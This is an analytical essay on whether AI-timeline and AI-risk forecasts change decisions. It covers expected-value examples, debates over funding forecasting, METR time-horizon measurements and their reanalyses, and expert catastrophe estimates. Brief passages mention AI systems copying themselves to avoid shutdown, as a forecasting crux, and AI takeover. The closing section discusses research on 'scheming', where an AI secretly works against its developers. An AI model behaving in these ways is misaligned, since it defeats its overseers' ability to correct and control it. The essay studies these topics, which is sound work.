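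### A worked example

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. Project A pays off fast, perhaps by adding safeguards to existing models. Project B pays off slowly, perhaps by training new researchers. In made-up units of benefit, the results depend on when powerful AI arrives:

| | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 4 |
| Project B | 2 | 12 |

If the funder thinks the two dates are equally likely, A is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and B is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7, so she has no reason to prefer one over the other.

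Suppose she could find out the date for certain before choosing. Half the time she would learn that AI is coming soon and pick A, for 10 units. The other half she would pick B, for 12. Her expected result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11, so perfect knowledge is worth 4 units to her.

Real forecasters make mistakes, so suppose hers is right 70% of the time, whether AI comes early or late. If he predicts "soon", the chance of early AI rises from 50% to 70%. A is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and B is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5, so she picks A. If he predicts "late", A is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 and B is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9, so she picks B. He makes each prediction half the time, so her expected result is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.6. Without the forecast it would be 7, so she shouldn't give up more than 1.6 units to get it.

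But if she is already 90% sure that AI is coming soon, A is worth 9.4 and B is worth 3 before she asks anyone. In 100 such situations, AI would come soon in 90, and the forecaster would wrongly predict "late" in 27 of those. It would come late in the other 10, and he would correctly predict "late" in 7. So even after he predicts "late", the chance of early AI is 27 in 34, or about 79%, which makes A worth about 8.8 and B about 4.1. She picks A whatever he predicts, so his forecast has no value for this decision.

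With these payoffs, the two projects are equally good when the chance of early AI is exactly 50%. A forecast has value only if it could move her across that line, and starting from 90% she would need a forecaster who is right more than 90% of the time. (Whether anyone can predict AI's arrival that well, or even 70% of the time, is a separate question.)

Risk estimates likewise matter to a decision only if they could change it. Someone who would already support a halt to AI development at a 2% chance of human extinction would make the same decision after learning that the chance is 20%. A company deciding whether its next model needs extra safeguards against misuse may be much closer to the level of risk at which it would add them, so a new estimate could change its decision.

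### Strategic confusion

Luke Muehlhauser argued in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022) that a lack of "strategic clarity" holds back work on existential risk from AI more than work on biological risk. He pointed out that even effective altruists who focus on AI risk disagree widely about timelines, how hard alignment is and what a good outcome would require. This makes it very hard to tell which intermediate goals would reduce the risk and which would increase it. For example, helping a careful company get ahead might give it time for safety work or make its rivals hurry.

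If he is right, information is worth more than the example above suggests, because both projects in that example did some good on either timeline. Suppose instead that a project has even odds of doing 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, depending on whether the funder has understood the situation. Its expected value is zero, so a cautious funder would not fund it. An adviser who is right 70% of the time would recommend it in half of all cases, and in those cases the funder could expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 units of good. The advice is therefore worth 2 units on average to a funder who would otherwise have done nothing.

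Muehlhauser's remedy was the worldview investigation, a fairly thorough report that gives a provisional, quantitative best guess about a fundamental question, such as when people will build transformative AI or how hard it will be to align. A worldview investigation can also examine a single consideration that should noticeably shift the answer to such a question. Open Philanthropy's reports on when transformative AI will arrive total about 1,185 pages, and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is about 90 pages.

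Muehlhauser advised researchers to commit to a number even though they can't fully justify it, and to limit the time they spend on details that probably won't change the rough answer. He also wanted them to keep asking which question mattered most for decisions about AI risk, even if another was more interesting. This advice applies much the same reasoning as the worked example to a researcher's time.

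Muehlhauser thought that one-off papers of under 100 pages rarely add much to strategic understanding, and that he had learned more from efforts that took one to five years of full-time work. A commenter found this odd, because research normally advances through short papers that other people criticise and combine. Muehlhauser replied that, in his opinion, this almost never works for strategic questions when different people write the papers, because they don't share the background knowledge that a single team builds up. If so, strategic clarity takes years of work, and a report that takes five years has to influence large decisions to be worth the effort.

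His most concrete example of research influencing a decision comes from outside AI. In 2017 he wrote a report of about 485 pages on which beings are conscious, and he says it helped Open Philanthropy decide to extend its animal welfare grants to fish. He is judging the effect of his own work, but he worked at Open Philanthropy and was well placed to know. He doesn't give an equivalent example for the AI reports.

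### Reasons to publish forecasts

Worldview investigations are usually written with a particular funder in mind, while many forecasts are for anyone who wants them. On the page for its closed Forecasting Fund, Coefficient Giving argues that explicit probabilities make assumptions clearer, because "probably" can mean 60% to one person and 90% to another. Stating a number also lets others check it later and learn whose predictions to trust. The organisation says it uses forecasting internally.

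A private forecast reaches only the people who ask for it. A company director who has staked her reputation on a plan may never commission a study of how it could fail, but she will find it harder to ignore a published forecast that her regulators have read. Forecasters who publish also don't have to know in advance who will need their forecasts.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* thinks that news outlets now publish more reasonable figures than they did during the 2016 American election, when many prominent outlets put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at around 99%. The commenter attributes the change largely to prediction markets, which have become popular and which journalists cite. This is one reader's impression, and it is about what people believe rather than what they do.

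Another commenter, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, runs an annual survey in which hundreds of people predict AI benchmark scores and company revenues a year ahead. The survey is meant to show whether AI is moving faster than people expected and who predicts it best. The commenter says its predictions aren't meant to be directly useful for important decisions. Knowing whose predictions to trust could still improve later decisions, but the commenter was unsure how much the survey had achieved and called the choice to repeat it in 2026 "borderline".

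A forecast not designed for a particular decision may not fit any decision very well. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, writes that prediction markets are hard to connect to real-world decisions and so may have an incentive to become casinos. He contrasts them with shares, which let someone who thinks a company will succeed act on that belief by investing in it.

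He also quotes a historical essay about George H. Butler, who described a path to escalation before American policy followed it. According to the essay, policymakers had the foresight they needed but stopped giving it weight once events seemed to support the optimists. In the worked example, the funder always acts on what she learns, which real decision-makers often fail to do.

### "Enough about AI timelines"

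In her post *Enough about AI timelines* (9 April 2025), Holly Elmore argued that most new timeline estimates aren't relevant to decisions. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models. She wrote that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close. She thought they should choose a project that would work across a wide range of timelines and get on with it.

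Adding a third project, C, to the funder's two illustrates her argument. C yields 9.5 units whether AI comes soon or late. After a prediction of "soon", the best alternative is A at 8.2, and after a prediction of "late" it is B at 9. The funder should choose C in both cases, so a forecast that was worth 1.6 units is now worth nothing. But the forecast loses its value only because C is nearly as good as the specialised project best suited to each timeline. If C yielded 7.5 units, the funder should follow the forecast again, which would raise her expected result from 7.5 to 8.6.

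Elmore thought a good estimate of timelines could be well worth making, both to guide one's own work and for outreach, and she exempted AI 2027 from her criticism. She objected mainly to constant small updates, which she thought people enjoyed partly because discussing them felt like a game. Michael Dickens agreed and added that people will never be very confident about how AI will go, so they need plans that still work if their forecast is wrong.

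She also thought that people use timelines badly. Some treat the median date as a deadline and abandon projects that would peak a little later. Suppose a project would produce 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of benefit over four successive years, and its leader comes to believe there is a 50% chance that AI will make the work pointless after the third year. Continuing would produce an expected 1 + 2 + 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 9 units. Spending the first year looking for something faster and then producing 2 units a year would produce an expected 0 + 2 + 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. Even if the deadline were certain, continuing would produce 6 units and switching only 4, so switching because of the forecast would make the leader's work less useful.

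The commenter tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but strongly disagreed that they already know enough. In tlevin's view, a narrower range of dates for the most important decisions about AI would help answer several practical questions. If the current American administration will make those decisions, campaigners need a different political strategy. If the decisions are a long way off, a student has more reason to go to graduate school and a philanthropist has more reason to save. The date also affects how closely the most important models will resemble today's, and so how useful current technical safety research will be.

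Another commenter, OscarD, gave a case where a small difference in dates matters. Someone who wants to specialise in influencing one American political party should lean much more towards the Republicans if transformative AI is likely before January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. On longer timelines the Democrats have roughly an even chance of holding the presidency.

David Manheim, by contrast, thought much of the policy discussion focuses too heavily on timelines, since a government facing 90% unemployment would need the same policies whether it had five years or seven, though he accepted that there would be important political differences. His example and OscarD's are broadly compatible, because two years matter when something else changes in between, such as the US president.

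Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines for people outside the field, took a position between Elmore's and tlevin's. He thought timelines had shortened so much between 2022 and 2024 that many effective altruists should reconsider their plans, but that nobody should adjust their plans from month to month. He also thought many people should keep building skills and organisations into the 2030s, because they might then have about ten times as much influence. If so, waiting is worth it unless the chance of being too late is above 90%, so even a large change in someone's timelines might not affect the choice.

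Elmore replied that career planning is one of the better reasons to think about timelines. She was more sceptical that timelines should affect which interventions people choose, and the discussion of her own intervention is most useful on this question.

Elmore considered a pause in AI development robust because it makes sense even if AI moves faster than expected. David Kristoffersson asked her about Carl Shulman's suggestion that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving extremely fast and a pause would matter most. If Shulman is right, campaigners need to know roughly when that will be. Elmore thought it was a mistake to try to time the campaign so cleverly. She expected PauseAI to gain influence as more people talked about the idea, rather than use its influence up.

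So the robustness of her plan depends partly on whether campaigning uses up political influence or builds it. Knowing timelines is much more valuable to her if campaigning uses it up. Another commenter, calebp, thought a pause campaign would need timelines anyway, for example to decide how quickly to spend its money and how to prepare for the first alarming incident.

Kristoffersson and Elmore also disagreed about what to forecast. Kristoffersson wanted forecasts of when various things would happen and what kinds of AI would exist, because different systems need different safety work. Elmore thought current knowledge was too coarse for that. The commenter Matrice Jacobine pointed to the complaint that timeline models mostly reflect a few assumptions, such as whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, and that refining the other numbers barely changes the result. If so, research on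 those assumptions should be worth more than another round of estimates.

### A demand for better decisions

A year later, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* challenged forecasting more generally. Play Podcasts lists an audio version from 26 April 2026, with Marcus Abramovitch as the author.

Abramovitch wrote that there is very little evidence of forecasts leading to "demonstrably better decisions" about the things effective altruists care about. Some funders defend forecasting as a long shot that could have huge benefits. He answered that funders who back long shots have to stop funding the ones that don't work, and that forecasting has received enough money for results to be visible by now. He also thought that if forecasts were really useful, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions, but that it has mostly gone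 to platforms and tools.

Critics and defenders of forecasting sometimes mean different things by the word. Gooen introduced a podcast debate with Eli Lifland about an earlier forecasting programme by noting that the unclear boundaries of "forecasting" led to different opinions of its importance. Abramovitch later explained that he mostly meant judgmental forecasting, the kind Philip Tetlock developed. The survey organiser from AI 2027 partly agreed with him about that kind, but was more excited about detailed scenarios and worldview investigations, whose main value is new ways of thinking about a problem. Abramovitch was sceptical of AI 2027 too, because he expected its predictions to fail and make safety advocates look silly.

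Abramovitch suggested that asking three smart people would be more useful than a prediction market on a distant question. This is a good challenge because the value of a forecast depends on what the funder could have learned without it. If the three people would be right 65% of the time, asking them would raise her expected result from 7 to 8.2 units. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would then add only 0.4 units.

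A commenter who studies forecasts in the social sciences replied that asking a few people is itself forecasting. Forecasting research also shows how to do it, since even five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a larger group. The commenter already uses forecasts to decide how many participants an experiment needs, so forecasts clearly affect that decision, although it isn't about AI.

Others thought Abramovitch had overlooked cases closer to his own concerns. One said AI timelines had influenced priorities within AI safety, but accepted that particular reports or expert opinions might have mattered much more than prediction markets. Another said that research on the difficulty of producing cheap cultured meat had plausibly moved millions of dollars to better uses, such as campaigns for cage-free hens. A third doubted whether that research had moved people in the right direction, which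 a shift in funding alone would not show.

### Rosenberg's evidence

Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute shared many of Abramovitch's concerns, but thought forecasting had achieved more than outsiders could see. His strongest examples were confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and had advised senior American national security officials. He also said officials became interested in the institute's test of AI forecasting after the results suggested that AI systems could match the best human forecasters in about a year.

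Outsiders can't check these claims. Rosenberg didn't name the companies or describe how the advice changed any decision. An official who is interested in a result may also do nothing about it. Companies and governments have reasons for secrecy, so the lack of public detail isn't strong evidence that the advice failed. But to judge whether it worked, donors who haven't seen the private evidence have to rely on the word of someone whose organisation depends on the answer.

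The director of the Swift Centre, another forecasting organisation, made similar claims. The centre says it has worked with leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team on a central policy. It earns most of its money from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions. This is some evidence that forecasts are useful, because clients have less reason than a philanthropist to pay for something that doesn't help them. It doesn't show that the help is good for everyone else. Abramovitch said he thought advising AI companies was probably harmful, though he didn't know enough to be sure.

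Rosenberg's best public example is Open Philanthropy's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. Rosenberg says it was partly inspired by findings from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the institute collected forecasts about threats to humanity. The forecasters expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects on the world didn't depend much on how fast benchmark scores rose. Both findings suggest that the existing benchmarks weren't measuring what people most needed to know.

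Rosenberg says the public call for proposals cites the tournament, which anyone can check. But his evidence for how much the tournament mattered is what people at Open Philanthropy told him, and outsiders can't verify that. They also can't tell whether Open Philanthropy would have launched the call without the tournament.

The funder also wasn't independent of the institute. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* records two grants to the institute worth $6,305,675 over three years. Open Philanthropy was more likely than most organisations to read the institute's work, so the case doesn't show that forecasts would influence a less sympathetic audience, though a funder arguably should use research it paid for. The decision was also about which tests to fund, and those tests won't make any AI system safer until someone builds them and acts on the results.

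The claims about citations are the easiest to check. Rosenberg lists newspapers and reports for policymakers, including the *International AI Safety Report*, that have cited the institute. These citations show that its forecasts reach people who might use them, but he gives weaker evidence that anyone then acted differently. His claim that timelines affect careers is easier to support, because 80,000 Hours openly uses timelines in its career advice. Showing that people chose better careers as a result would take much more work.

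Rosenberg himself said he had "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future. A funder could probably reduce that uncertainty by asking her staff to write down their plans before they see a forecast, then comparing those plans with what they do afterwards. The commenter who studies forecasts in the social sciences is planning a more rigorous test, a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Such a trial would show whether forecasts change what people do, but it would take longer to find out whether those changes lead to better results.

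### Why a date doesn't settle a budget

Even a forecast that everyone believes may not settle how to allocate resources. Researchers at Rethink Priorities often heard people working on other causes say that powerful AI is coming soon and therefore makes work on anything else almost useless. They examined this claim and found three arguments for it. AI might solve the other problems, it might kill everyone and make those problems irrelevant, or it might change the world so much that people should save their resources and make new plans afterwards.

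The researchers responded that a timeline alone doesn't support any of these arguments. Even if AI invents cheap cultured meat, factory farming could continue for years while companies build factories and customers come to accept the product. Better conditions for hens would still be worth having in the meantime. If there is a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, other work keeps much of its value in the remaining 90% of cases. And if AI makes the future too uncertain for current animal welfare plans, the future may also be too uncertain for current AI safety plans.

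They also gave the example of Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government. None of these came about. Russell didn't need a timeline for nuclear weapons, because they already existed, but he still misjudged what they would do to the world.

A funder also can't tell from risk estimates alone where money would do the most good. The researchers cite Toby Ord's estimates, which he has since revised slightly, of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century and a 1 in 1,000 chance from nuclear war. The AI risk is 100 times as large, so if a million dollars would cut either risk by the same proportion, it would do 100 times as much good spent on reducing AI risk. But if it would cut the nuclear risk by 1% of its size and the AI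 risk by only 0.005%, it would do twice as much good spent on nuclear risk.

The researchers accepted that AI projects might be more cost-effective than others even if AI doesn't undermine the alternatives, and they weren't arguing that AI work should get less money. One commenter thought this cost-effectiveness was the main argument for prioritising AI and that they had left it out. Another suggested that AI might reduce the expected value of other work by 50–90%, which could justify moving a lot of money even though that work would still have some value. For example, if an animal welfare project would have produced 10 units of benefit and AI reduces this by 70%, it still produces 3. That is more than an AI project that produces 2 units for the same money but less than one that produces 5, so a funder still has to compare the projects.

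Allocations within AI safety also depend on what other people are doing. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay about uncertainty over when transformative AI will arrive, thought professionals working on AI were already hedging strongly against an early date. Suppose the funder in the worked example believes there is a 70% chance of early AI. She would normally choose project A, which is worth 8.2 units, over B, which is worth 5. But if other funders have already paid for most of A's work, her money might add only 3 units if AI comes soon and 2 if it comes late. A is then worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7 units, so she should fund B, the slow project, even though she expects AI to come soon.

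## Whether the forecasts are reliable enough to count as research

A funder still has to judge the quality of a forecast before acting on it. Other people should be able to see how its author reached it and, ideally, find out later how far off it was. The forecast doesn't have to be right, because good research can produce a wrong answer.

Work called forecasting varies a lot in how easily others can check it. METR measures what existing AI systems can do, and others can check its measurements. If someone says that AI will pass a certain test by 2028, anyone can score the claim in 2028. But nobody can score an estimate of the probability of human extinction this century in time to use the result.

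### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them while being timed. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, takes about eight hours.

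A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and software scores the results. METR assumes that the system's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the system's successes and failures. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

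Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this rate more than their estimate of any one system's horizon. If their tasks were unusually easy for AI, every horizon estimate would be too long, but the growth rate would be much the same.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can do whatever a person does in two hours. It also doesn't mean that the system works for two hours.

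The people METR timed were also new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour" task might therefore take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes.

Horizons outside software can be very different. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because the systems perceive images poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. However carefully METR measures horizons, the measurements alone can't support that claim.

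### The top of the range

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs many long tasks that the system fails. By 2026 it had about 230 tasks, but none was longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described this expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems could do almost all of it.

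With so few long tasks, the answer depends heavily on choices that would otherwise matter little. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests several of them on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR had put at about 12 hours:

- Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When the analyst changed all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few easy failures had forced the curve to slope gently, so it reached 50% further out.
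- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.
- The task lengths are themselves rough. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the analyst's estimate of the true length, and the longest tasks are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best systems' horizons by about 30%, though the analyst couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

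METR had also made a mistake in its curve-fitting, and correcting it in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Most reasonable alternatives would lower the top values further, but the results generally stay within the very wide published intervals.

Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), then reanalysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of its length, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did on all 12 of their measures.

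Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that there is no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern as existing ones. If 40-hour tasks turned out to be barely harder for AI than 20-hour ones, a small improvement in a system could double its measured horizon.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

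In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI systems' designs useful. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but people have to judge the answers, so the scores may be harder to reproduce.

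It is a good sign for time horizons as research that METR published its data and code, admitted a mistake and listed reasons to doubt its own highest numbers, and that outsiders improved on its method.

METR's study of Anthropic is much harder to check. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

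### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts that give dates can be checked against events, and specialist forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

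The institute reported a similar problem in 2026, when it said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Josh Rosenberg wrote in a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that he had been "underwhelmed" by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities, with exceptions such as forecasts about how much AI helps people in controlled studies. He thought documenting the error was worthwhile, but that identifying experts whom people should trust would be much more useful. The institute is trying to identify them by repeatedly surveying a panel.

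METR's 2025 trend can also be roughly scored. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every 207 days, the best system in March 2026 would have reached about five and a half hours, below METR's entire interval for Mythos Preview. Kwa and colleagues also reported a doubling time of 143 days for systems from 2024 alone, which would give about nine hours, just inside the interval. The faster trend did better, though the test is imprecise because METR changed its tasks in between.

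Forecasters close to the field have also expected too little. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. Zvi also says the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, but the bottom of its range is 1.3, so Greenblatt may not have been far wrong.

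Other forecasts have instead predicted progress that was too fast. In the AI Futures Project's original AI 2027 scenario, AI systems could, by late 2026, do software tasks that take people months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts like this with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for things like ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

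Naam calculates that the usual method of estimating horizons gives an answer 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This overstates METR's error, because his comparison uses an estimate derived from a general index of AI capabilities, and METR has never claimed that its task lengths apply to people who already know the work. He says the difference between a general programmer and an expert was thought to be up to tenfold, which would explain only some of the gap.

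A forecaster can underestimate AI's benchmark scores and still overestimate what it will do at work. Before trusting a forecaster's record, a funder should check what kinds of predictions it covers. Years of accurate predictions about benchmarks would be weak evidence that someone can predict when AI will run a laboratory.

The same problem affects comparisons between timelines. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that general AI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of general AI by 2050 at only 40%. The AI Futures Project's scenario had a superhuman coder arriving in 2027. Its forecasters have since revised their dates, and Rosenberg mentions researchers who now expect superhuman coders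 by 2029.

The two groups were forecasting different events, so the gap of at least two decades between their forecasts is not necessarily a disagreement. A superhuman coder has to match the best programmers at an AI company while working faster and more cheaply. The panel's general AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law and management. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2029 and the second in 2050. But they would need to explain why AI systems that can do most of the programming at AI companies would take another 21 years to meet the panel's standard, and many people on the AI Futures Project's side of the debate would find that implausible.

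### Probabilities of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's best-known study of AI risk began in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about it. The concerned half were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptical half were mostly superforecasters. The institute had them read and discuss each other's arguments and look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the longer-term risk. One crux was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

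The main outcome forecast was an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median probability was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%.

Rosenberg says the institute wanted a broader definition, closer to Toby Ord's, which also covers futures where people survive but permanently lose their potential. After several interviews with experts, it couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether this had happened. The concerned group's advisers thought extinction and collapse covered enough of what worried them. But a future in which AI systems held all the power and kept a few billion people alive wouldn't count, and some safety researchers would consider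 that one of the main dangers. Rosenberg hopes to write better questions about AI takeover for later studies.

To check whether the strange million-year condition explained the results, the institute also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics thought this was much more likely than an existential catastrophe, but the gap between the two groups was still very large.

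Discussion did little to close the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups. Even learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to close it by only about one percentage point. The groups agreed more about the longer term. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, on a broader definition that included very low wellbeing. So part of their disagreement was about how quickly AI could do such harm.

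These medians are poor estimates of the risk. The study had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so an average of their answers would mostly reflect how many people it invited from each side. The study is more useful as research on why people disagree. It gives good evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause, since weeks of discussion would probably have cleared that up.

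Scoring the forecasts wouldn't settle who was right either. If such mass death occurs by 2100, there may be nobody left to score them. If it doesn't, the person who said 32% gets a Brier score of about 0.10 and the person who said 1% gets 0.0001. The lower score is better, but events with a 32% chance usually don't happen, so the first person could still have been right. Telling the two apart with confidence would require many similar centuries.

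### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier drivers, they argued, but no past events are similar enough to human extinction by AI. An astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and affect society.

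The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's judgment, which we often trust because she has been right before. But her record consists of more common events over shorter periods. Someone who has forecast hundreds of elections accurately may still be unable to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, and a few hundred questions are too few to reveal this. Narayanan and Kapoor thought governments shouldn't use such estimates to justify burdensome restrictions, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

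Kapoor's objection isn't to measurement. Newsroom America quotes him welcoming METR's move towards more creative evaluations in November.

The usual reply is that a decision implies some probability even if nobody writes it down. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a regulation costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, and that avoiding the catastrophe is worth $100 trillion. The regulation is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the regulation is acting as if the chance were lower, even if its officials say they have no idea what it is.

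This reply is right that governments can't avoid the question, but it doesn't show that forecasters' answers are any good. In this example they don't need to be very good, because the concerned group's median of 20% and the sceptical group's median of 0.12% are both above the 0.1% threshold. But if the regulation cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10%, and the two groups would give opposite advice. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for expensive policies like this, where the decision depends on which group one believes and neither has a track record that could settle the choice.

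Even then, writing the number down has some value. An official who sees that a $1 trillion policy is justified only if the chance of catastrophe is at least 10% can ask its supporters to defend that figure. But a median forecast of 20% is not a measurement in the way that a failure rate or a time horizon is.

### Forum posts and peer review

Much of this work appears on forums and blogs instead of in journals, which makes some academics doubt that it is research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also makes this complaint about technical safety research. Researchers often post results on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Joining the Alignment Forum requires winning the trust of existing members, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough.

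The main reason for publishing this way is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. A forecast of what AI will do next year might lose much of its value during review. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems. It is unpaid and laborious, and overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to do it often enough that the machine-learning conference ICML condemned the practice.

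But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, found that safety researchers outside universities also gave less impressive reasons for avoiding the usual venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others that they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper. Transformer argues that a small community whose members share funders, homes and friends can mistake agreement for truth. (It discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

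This worry seems especially serious for forecasts of catastrophe. A friendly reader may still find a mistake in a team's code, but if the team and its readers all assume that a highly capable AI system will seek power, they may not notice that the assumption needs defending.

Peer review matters less for METR's measurements, because anyone can reanalyse the data. Nguyen and Fithian cite critiques of METR's work from Substack, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum alongside academic papers. Forum readers and university statisticians examined the same numbers, and both produced useful criticism. A reviewer of a catastrophe estimate could ask the forecaster to define the outcome more clearly or justify a step in the argument, but couldn't check the final probability.

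### Do technical safety results meet the same standards?

People complain that forecasters' expectations can shape their conclusions, but some technical work has the same problem. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", where an AI system secretly works against its developers, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers hoped to find language and read too much into what the apes did. The paper warns that people who are already worried about AI may similarly over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour, and that most of the papers claiming to find it come from a small, overlapping group of authors.

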